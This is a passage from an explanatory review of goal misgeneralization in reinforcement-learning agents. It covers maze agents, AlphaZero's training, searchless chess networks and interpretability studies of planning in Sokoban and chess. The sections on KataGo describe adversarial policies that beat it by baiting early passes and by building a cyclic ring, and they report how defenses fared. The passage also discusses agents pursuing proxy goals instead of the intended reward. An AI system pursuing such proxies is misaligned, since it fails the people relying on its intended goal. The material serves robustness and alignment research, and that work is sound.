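A version of the model given only the most recent goal was 77.28 percent accurate, about ten points below the full model. A version given both goals but not their order was 87.10 percent accurate, almost the same as the full model. What an agent learned earlier therefore matters a great deal, while the order of the stages matters mainly when the two goals share a feature. Brown and Young suspect that their model doesn't yet fully capture the effects of order.

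### A maze where color won

Langosco and colleagues tested color against shape earlier and got the opposite result. They trained an agent in mazes where the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 runs, not counting runs where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) identifies a problem with this test. The agent saw mazes up to 25 squares wide in an image 64 pixels wide, so a square could be only two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the image had erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20 percent, and an agent can't choose an object that isn't in its image. Even when both objects were visible, each consisted of one to four colored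 pixels, which is hardly enough to show a shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the test with 5-by-5 mazes, clearly visible shapes and pure colors, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the training levels. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the vanishing lines weren't the whole explanation. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

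The likely reason is that the image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is bright in both the red and green grids. A network can learn to find the yellow line using either. If it relies on the green grid, a yellow gem stands out but a red line doesn't, so the agent goes to the gem. If it relies on the red grid, a green line doesn't stand out. On plain black backgrounds, agents offered a red line and a green line split roughly evenly between them. How strongly an agent favored green in that test accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly it favored the yellow gem over the red line.

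Much of the apparent preference for color over shape therefore depended on which grid the network happened to use, and a different random seed could change it. Part of the behavior remains unexplained. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents on a red line against black, only one grid showed the line, yet the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

The effect of the seed is also a reason to be cautious about Brown and Young's results, because they trained each agent with a single seed. Their averages over many agents should be fairly reliable, but the difference between the red-cross agent and the red-diamond agent could be partly luck.

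### Why the two results might differ

Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to a known bias of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. This can't explain the clash, since Langosco's agent had a convolutional network too. The evidence for a general bias is also mixed. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained to name objects in photographs grouped new objects by shape more than by color, but the strength of the preference varied greatly between random seeds. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) taught networks names that depended only on shape. Before any training, their convolutional network matched objects by color slightly more often than by shape (42 percent against 38). When they made the names depend on color instead, the network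 developed a color bias, and it needed less data than it had needed for a shape bias. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) concluded that these networks have no intrinsic shape bias.

Other explanations are conjecture, because nobody has compared the two mazes by changing only one thing at a time. The simplest is that resolution made the difference, since Brown and Young drew each square 16 pixels wide, enough for a recognizable cross. But shapes were also visible in the rebuilt 5 by 5 mazes, where most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

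The thickness of the objects may matter too. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors both helped to predict the label. The network relied too much on the larger object, even when the smaller one was the better guide. A solid diamond probably shows more color than a cross, which would fit the red-diamond agent's preference for red. But the yellow-line agent also preferred color, even though the line was thin.

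The background could also be responsible. Brown and Young's open squares can't have been black, since black objects were visible on them. If they were white, a red cross and a blue cross would both leave the same dark cross in the green grid, so a network that relied on this grid would treat the two alike and seem to prefer shape. On a black background, a red line and a green line appear in different grids. Repeating Brown and Young's experiment on black would test this.

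### How long a goal is for a network

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) came close to measuring how long a rule is when a network has to represent it. They trained image classifiers on simple symbols whose color, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. Each of these features takes one line to look up in the code that draws the symbols, but three kinds of network relied mainly on color. The researchers then looked for the smallest network of one type that could learn each feature by itself. Color took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 weren't enough for orientation.

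The ranking agrees with the simplicity bias of neural networks, but it puts color far ahead of shape, which was not the case in Brown and Young's mazes. Features seem to have no fixed order of difficulty that a designer could look up. The order depends on how the images present the object and on what the network has learned before, and the reward code contains neither.

Early training can matter even when networks end up looking equally skilled. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper, describes networks that had to classify images by shape while texture usually gave the same answer. After ordinary training, a small convolutional network was right on only 5.6 percent of images where shape and texture disagreed. A network that first saw images with random textures got 81.2 percent of them right. Both networks scored just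 under 90 percent on images where shape and texture agreed. The images with random textures were also corrective examples, so the difference isn't due only to the order of training.

### Goals that have no color or shape

In all these experiments, a few pixels in one place are enough to identify the goal. "Win the game" and "give a correct answer" are also short goals with simple checks, but no patch of an image corresponds to them. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) found that a network favored a low-level cue over a more abstract one when both were equally present. The abstract cue, a set of symbols, also took by far the most training to learn. This hints that more abstract goals may be harder to learn, though a symbol in a picture is much less abstract than winning a game.

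Latent policy gradients also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This assumption doesn't fit a goal like "reach the object that matches the color of the door." The agent should prefer red objects when the door is red and blue ones when it is blue, but fixed values for red and blue always favor the same color. The method could use a different formula for value, and Brown and Young tried one that included pairs of features. That version predicted their agents slightly less well, but none of the goals they tested depended on a relation between two things.

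Their networks also started from random parameters, so the first goal had no earlier learning to compete with. Brown and Young hope to extend the work to large AI models, which go through several stages of training on different objectives. Persistence and blocking could well occur in these models too, but we can't tell from the mazes which of their many existing features a new goal would attach to.

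## Go and chess programs rewarded only for winning

Programs that learn from the results of games against themselves play chess and Go better than any person, even though no single patch of an image shows that a game is won. They are the best evidence that training on a simple reward can teach a system to pursue the intended goal skillfully in new situations.

### AlphaZero's training loop

The standard example is AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and no examples of good play. Its neural network, with parameters $\theta$, takes in a board position $s$ and produces two outputs:

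$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

One part of the network, the policy head, outputs $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for every move. Another part, the value head, outputs $v$, a prediction of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The parameters start at random values, and training repeats these steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play into a growing tree of positions until it reaches a new one, which the network evaluates. The simulations favor moves that have a high probability from the policy head, that have led to high values so far, and that few earlier simulations have tried. This is Monte Carlo tree search.
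2. The program counts how many simulations went through each possible move. The shares form a list of probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program draws its move from them. Some added noise makes it explore moves that the policy head rates as poor.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network on positions from these games, and the next games use the adjusted network.

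The quantity that gradient descent reduces in the last step is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the policy head's probabilities match the share of visits each move received in the search. The third, weighted by a constant $c$, penalizes large parameters.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the policy head gives them probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The simulations visit them 80, 640 and 80 times, so $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is 10, 80 and 10 percent. The second term is then about 1.19, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.64 if $\mathbf{p}$ matched $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. If the value head predicted 0.5 and the player went on to win, the first term is $(1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$.

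REINFORCE multiplies each change to the policy by the reward. AlphaZero instead uses the result of the game only as a target for the value head, and trains the policy head to imitate the search. The search usually finds better moves than the policy head would by itself because it looks ahead. Imitating it therefore improves the policy head, which improves later searches.

### Where the objective sits

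AlphaZero's definition of winning is ordinary code outside the network. This code scores finished games in training and also runs during the search. When a simulation reaches checkmate, the search uses the exact result from this code instead of the network's estimate. In this respect, AlphaZero resembles the planner with a separate term for its goal.

But most simulations in the middle of a game stop long before the end and rely on the value head, which could have learned a proxy such as being ahead in pieces. Training works against this because if the program gives up a good position to win a rook and then loses, the result of −1 lowers the value it assigns to such positions. The result is always correct, unlike the judgment of the people who watched a claw through a camera.

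Silver and colleagues also point out that the search averages the network's estimates over many positions, so individual errors tend to cancel. The alpha-beta search of older chess programs instead passes the largest errors up to the move it is evaluating. But if the network misjudges a feature that all these positions share, averaging won't cancel the error.

### Self-play and coverage

Self-play produces many corrective cases on its own, because the opponent improves along with the player. If a program takes every pawn it can, its opponent can learn to offer pawns as bait, and taking them stops helping it win. In the cheese maze, by contrast, somebody had to think of moving the cheese. The Pong agents that followed the other paddle did not get such cases from their opponent, since it was built in and never changed.

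AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. Its 700,000 updates used 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion in all.

Silver and colleagues tested how widely the resulting skill applied by starting games from the 12 most popular human openings. AlphaZero played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish from each opening and beat it convincingly, so its strength didn't depend on steering the game into a few favorite lines. But AlphaZero had discovered all 12 openings in self-play and played them frequently, so the positions were familiar to it.

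### Results in 2017 and strength today

AlphaZero played its main matches against leading chess, shogi and Go programs, with 100 games per match and one minute per move. In chess, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. In shogi, it beat the champion program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and in Go it beat AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

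The training method was almost identical for the three games, but each game had its own network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. The networks did not acquire a general aim of winning that they could apply to any game.

The best-known open-source successor in chess is Leela Chess Zero. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites a computer rating list from April 2026 that put Leela at 3444 and Stockfish at 3652. By the usual Elo formula, that 208-point gap means Stockfish would score about 77 percent against Leela. Stockfish now also evaluates positions with a neural network, but it largely keeps its older style of search. So learning from self-play no longer produces the strongest chess program, though it still produces one far beyond human level.

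KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, who began each game with a two-stone advantage. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). At the start of the third game, the two stones were worth about 18.5 points and gave him a 99 percent chance of winning.

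The time limits also favored Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. KataGo had to stop computing during his turns, according to the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026)). Shin won by avoiding fights and protecting his lead. The result suggests that KataGo is about two stones stronger than the best human under these conditions, but not that a person could beat it in an even match by normal play.

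### Games that needed denser rewards

Rewarding only wins has not always been enough. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, was also rewarded for things human players track, such as gold, kills and deaths. A match takes around 45 minutes and thousands of decisions, so the final result is weak evidence of whether any one step was good. AlphaZero faces a milder form of this problem, and its search helps by providing a target for every move, but OpenAI Five had no such search.

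Adding intermediate rewards, known as reward shaping, can bring back the risk of rewarding the wrong thing. One kind avoids this. Dionisopoulos and colleagues describe a reward for a chess move equal to the change in an engine's evaluation $V$ of the position:

$$r_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Over a whole game, these rewards add up to $V(s_T) - V(s_0)$, because the intermediate evaluations cancel. The program can't change the starting position $s_0$, so if $V$ is exact at the end of the game, maximizing the total is the same as maximizing the result. Rewards for kills don't cancel like this, and a team could in principle collect them in ways that hurt its chances of winning the match.

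The cancellation also fails if training scores single moves. When Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a language model to play chess, they rewarded each move according to how a chess engine ranked it among the legal moves. This gives the model immediate feedback, but any mistake in the engine's ranking also makes the reward wrong.

### Chess without search

AlphaZero searches while it plays, so its results don't show how much of its pursuit of winning comes from the network itself. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared programs with and without search in a tournament. In the table, "policy head alone" means playing the move with the highest probability, and "value head alone" means playing the move that leads to the position with the best evaluation.

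| Program | Policy head alone | Value head alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds at least 440 rating points in each case. The networks still play strong chess without it, so a good deal of the winning behavior must be in their parameters.

Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move. The training data contained 15.3 billion of these estimates, for positions from 10 million online games. The network plays by scoring every legal move and picking the best, without searching, and it never learned from the results of its own games. Its rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess is at grandmaster level, and it solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles.

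This strong player sometimes failed to win from winning positions. A smaller version of the network once had two knight moves that forced checkmate, one in three moves and the other in five, and it chose the slower one. The slower mate still wins if the network completes it, but the network has no record of its earlier moves and might switch to a different plan on the next turn. Enough of these switches in a row can lead to a draw or even a loss.

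The cause was in the training data. Whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, Ruoss and colleagues recorded a 100 percent chance of winning, no matter how many moves away the checkmate was. If every move that keeps a forced win has the same value, a player that picks the highest-valued move has no reason to choose one that brings checkmate closer. It pursues positions in which a win is certain without necessarily winning the game.

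AlphaZero also gets +1 for a win regardless of how long it takes. But its value head learns from the results of its own games, and a chess game that exceeds a maximum length counts as a draw. If AlphaZero repeatedly dithered in winning positions, it would therefore learn to value them less. Stockfish's 100 percent, by contrast, describes what a player could achieve with Stockfish's ability to search, which the searchless network lacks.

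Ruoss and colleagues dealt with the problem by bringing search back at the end of games. When the network's top five moves all score above 99 percent and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays the move Stockfish ranks highest. They suspect that indecision also contributed to the network's much lower rating of 2299 against other programs, which, unlike people, don't tend to resign lost games. But ratings from the two groups may not be comparable, and programs may be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

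### Unfamiliar positions and changed rules

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's best move. They removed from its training data all positions where a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color. Then they tested it on these and other unfamiliar positions.

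| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Familiar positions from ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many white knights and rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network almost always followed the rules, but its agreement with Stockfish varied widely. Agreement is an imperfect measure of good play because some positions have many good moves. The puzzles usually have only one right move, and the unfamiliar pieces made little difference there. In the last row, White's advantage is so large that many moves may win, so the 2 percent agreement doesn't show that the network gave up the win.

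Whole games provide clearer evidence. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row but keeps the usual goal, the network's Lichess rating was about the same as in ordinary chess (1571 against 1550). But in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it placed third in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that both people and the network lose the help of memorized openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches as well as before.

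They also tried Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network came last, behind five weakened versions of a chess program adapted for variants. Although nobody had told it about the new goal, it won 76 of its 250 games as Black, whose goal had changed, and only 31 of 250 as White, whose goal was still checkmate. It probably did better as Black because capturing pieces is a good habit in both chess and Horde. A win rate in an unfamiliar game can therefore rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with the player's goal.

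### Two ways to beat KataGo

The strongest evidence against these programs comes from opponents trained specifically to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. The attackers learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, but used KataGo's own network to predict its replies during search.

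In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A group of stones is captured when it has no empty points next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. The game ends when both players pass. The first attacker left scattered stones in areas that KataGo controlled and got KataGo to pass too early. People would normally remove these stones before counting because they could not avoid capture. But KataGo had trained under a simpler set of rules for computers, in which such stones stay on the board and count, and the attacker was ahead under those rules.

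This attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it could still change the outcome, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. In what they call the cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring and captures it. They measured KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of simulations per move.

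| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, the setting at which it lost 973 of the 1,000 games. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, in one case after giving the program a nine-stone advantage.

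If self-play covered the game, it should have exposed such a large weakness. In a comment on a post about the later research, KataGo's developer explains that these rings are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little data to judge them and doesn't generalize well from other fights between large groups. Self-play gives neither player a reason to create more of these positions. Both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly rates a ring as safe, the opponent has no reason to attack it. An adversary that looks for regret can miss weaknesses in a similar way when it estimates the best possible reward from what the agent has already achieved.

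Wang notes that Go programs used to share other weaknesses, including the Flying Dagger (a complicated opening sequence) and the ladder (a simple chase that runs across the board). Their developers fixed both with targeted measures.

### Three defenses

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether better training could also remove the weakness to rings. They trained new attackers against each of three defenses.

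The first defense was already in use. Since December 2022, KataGo's developer had started a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings, at first 0.08 percent and later a few tenths of a percent. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18 percent of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker.

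KataGo uses a convolutional network, and readers of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* had asked whether that caused the failures. For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits.

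The table combines their results with one figure from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research.

| Defense | New attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
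| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defended programs still lost to some form of the cyclic attack. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95 percent of the time, but lost to the next one, which used a slightly different ring. To a human player, these variations look much the same and are about equally easy to handle. The transformer's losses show that the problem isn't limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is the likely cause.

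The defenses did make attacks require more computation. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4 percent of games once KataGo had 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help. Tseng and colleagues believe a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents. As of late 2026, no published defense for a Go program seems to hold up against newly trained attackers.

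In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't capture one in return, because Go has a rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, describes this as a blind spot of two or three moves, which is why search fixes it more easily. He found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he switched to another version of the repetition rule. The choice of version almost never matters in ordinary games, so training did little to make the network account for it.

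### A different goal or a misjudged position?

These losses could be a form of goal misgeneralization. In self-play, the winner normally has certain kinds of positions, such as large connected groups around a lot of territory. Perhaps KataGo learned to bring about such positions rather than to win, and the attacker found ones that lose, much as the CoinRun experimenters moved the coin away from the end of the level. Alternatively, KataGo may play to win but wrongly evaluate the ring as safe.

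KataGo's own predictions seem to favor the second explanation, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the ring is captured. This estimate comes from the value head, which both predicts the result and guides the search toward certain positions. If the value head had learned to value large connected groups instead of winning, it would also have output 99 percent. As long as the search stops well before the end of the game, the same number can be described as KataGo overestimating its chances or as KataGo aiming for the wrong kind of position.

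Giving KataGo more search helps to show whether it loses because it has a different goal or because it misjudges positions. An agent with a different goal should pursue that goal more effectively with more search, so it should lose to the attacker at least as often. KataGo instead loses less often, and Wang and colleagues found that it also judges the decisive positions more accurately. This favors misjudgment, although even ten million visits didn't prevent most of the losses.

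Shah and colleagues use extra training to test for ability, and that test gives similar evidence here. After more training, KataGo could stop each known attack but not the next variation. It therefore seems to lack skill in judging rings, since a program that had the skill and lacked only the right aim should have improved against all the attacks. It is also hard to name a goal that KataGo achieves by letting its own ring die.

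The attack that gets KataGo to pass is a better candidate for a case where the system learned a different goal, because the alternative goal is easy to state. KataGo played as if the goal were to be ahead after hopeless stones are removed, which is how people count, and by that standard it was ahead when it passed. Yet this version of KataGo played without search. When Wang and colleagues gave it just eight visits per move, the same attacker's win rate fell from 99.9 to 15 percent, though an attacker that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88 percent of games. Two passes end the game, so even a short search can reach a position that the rules score exactly.

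A more direct test would change what the network computes about a ring and see how its moves change. Wang and colleagues compared two boards that differ by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. A few of the network's internal signals differed sharply between the boards, and training on ring positions had changed the same signals. If researchers altered these signals so that the network detected the danger, and the policy head then defended the ring without search, the fault would be in how the network evaluates the position. They would learn little from the same test with search switched on, because the search favours positions that the value head rates highly.

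## What researchers find inside trained players

KataGo's games alone couldn't show whether it pursued the wrong kind of position or pursued the right kind but misjudged which positions qualified. Researchers have examined the internal computation of some other game-playing networks to find out whether a network trained on a correct reward contains anything that corresponds to the goal, and whether that part controls what the network does.

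### Ways to look inside a network

A trained network's parameters stay fixed while it plays, but each new observation produces different numbers in its layers. Researchers call these numbers activations and study them in several ways.

- *Probing*: as in the grid experiment with a language model, they train a small classifier to read some piece of information from the activations.
- *Activation patching*: they run the network on two situations, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes.
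- *Ablation*: they set some activations or connections to zero, or to an average value, and see what the network can no longer do.
- *Steering*: they add something to the activations to push the behavior in a chosen direction.
- *Logit lens*: they take the part of the network that turns the last layer's activations into a decision and apply it to an earlier layer. The result is roughly the decision the network would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

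Probes can't show that the network uses the information they find, and patching, as Cruz notes, can miss an effect that many components share. The results also depend on when researchers measure. Arghal and colleagues let their language model reason before it moved through the grid, and after the reasoning its activations carried less information about the map and more about the next move.

### The mouse that could locate the cheese

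In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of the mice from Langosco's experiments with a widened cheese region. It had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the upper right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the upper-right corner split at some point.

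The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy, so the choice depended on the layout. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. A mouse that was only trying to reach the cheese quickly would not need the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese nearby in the image triggers the pursuit.

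The researchers then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. A layer about halfway through the network produces 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers in which each position corresponds to an area of the maze. In 11 of the channels, the numbers were high where the cheese was.

To test whether these channels affected the mouse's moves, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the moves mainly by carrying information about the cheese's position.

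The researchers also tried a much smaller edit, setting just one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to a high value. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze. But they couldn't send it everywhere, and it was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the upper right. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

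The edit seems closer to giving the mouse a false belief than a new goal, because the channels carry the cheese's position and the rest of the network responds as if cheese were there. A steering vector is a better candidate for editing the goal itself. Mini and colleagues made one from the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but even this often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding a vector for the upper right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. If the network had one adjustable strength for each goal, adding and subtracting should both have worked.

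Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse pursues several goals, depending on the context. A single rule that weighs nearby cheese against a general tendency to move to the upper right would fit the results equally well. Either way, training had produced a detector for cheese, which is exactly what the reward function rewarded, but the mouse still passed the cheese by in more than a quarter of these mazes.

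### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A typical reward function gives 10 points for solving the level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and subtracts 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game with no built-in planning procedure or model of the game's rules. Its network has three layers, which run three times before each move, and it carries activations over to the next move. To count as planning, the agent had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

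For the first condition, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Each probe used only one layer's 32 activations for that square, but it did far better than a probe that used the board directly. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The arrows also changed before the agent moved, which was evidence that it was evaluating its plans. In one level, they first followed an obvious route that couldn't work and then switched to a longer one. In another, the agent changed which target it planned to push a box to. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps.

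To test whether the agent acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent both took the long route and solved the level. This worked in 90 to 99 percent of attempts to redirect the agent's path, depending on the layer, and in 56 to 81 percent of attempts to redirect a box's path. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in 4 to 34 percent.

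The edit changed the route, but the agent still got the boxes to their targets. This is better evidence of a goal than the edits to the mouse, because an agent that had only memorized useful moves for familiar situations would be less likely to recover.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how another network of this type builds its plans. They could read the plan without a probe, because 59 of the network's 96 channels each mark squares where a box or the agent will move in one or more specific directions. When they erased what these channels carried over from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent.

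The network constructs a plan roughly as follows.

1. Filters that respond to boxes and targets in the image start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other filters extend each piece square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favor straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a piece of path and erase part of it. Another route can then take its place.
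4. Where several directions compete for the same square, the strongest suppresses the others.

The network thus uses target squares as starting points for paths when it works backwards. Eight other channels mostly mark the targets, and some also help stop paths from running past them. None of the channel groups that Taufeeque and colleagues identified represents a solved level, though they couldn't interpret 21 channels. Their ablation also gives little evidence about how important the target channels are, because it removed only what those channels had stored, and the network could find the targets again in the next image.

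Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each step, but the network's plan leaves out this penalty, since the activations along a path don't reflect its length. The network still usually picks short paths because a short path is completed sooner and then suppresses the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by writing two unfinished paths into the network's activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path was three squares from completion and the shorter path was two, it chose the shorter one.

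So the network follows something like "take the plan that connects first", a proxy that normally leads to the same choice as "take the shortest route." The researchers had to create a case inside the network where the two rules lead to different choices, because no ordinary Sokoban level would have revealed this. As far as anyone knows, the proxy is harmless.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network settles whether a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, can arise in an agent. The evidence for the search is strong, and they found the same structures in four more networks trained from different random seeds. But all of these networks have a design suited to planning on a grid, with a set of activations for every square and repeated computation before each move. Bush and colleagues also report some evidence of planning in a more ordinary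 network, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess networks are a harder test because the game has no marked square to reach. Players win by checkmate, which can happen anywhere on the board and in many ways. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which learned to imitate the results of search but played without search in this study. The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't.

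The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. For every puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that spoiled the winning move, then patched activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. One important square was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Patching that square in one of the later layers typically reduced the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the changed square and the square where the first move lands, no other square had an effect larger than the equivalent of a fall from 50 to about 37 percent.

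They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of its connections to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the probability of the right move from 50 percent to 18 percent or less. A probe could predict where the player's following move would land with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

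Cruz extended the analysis and found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the traces were fainter for later moves. In positions with two good options, the network processed both lines of play. The component that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while a neighboring one was more active when it didn't. This is the closest anyone has come to finding the rule for winning inside the network, but it falls well short of a general representation of winning. Cruz acknowledges that either true planning or sophisticated pattern matching could explain the results.

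### Winning moves that don't reach the output

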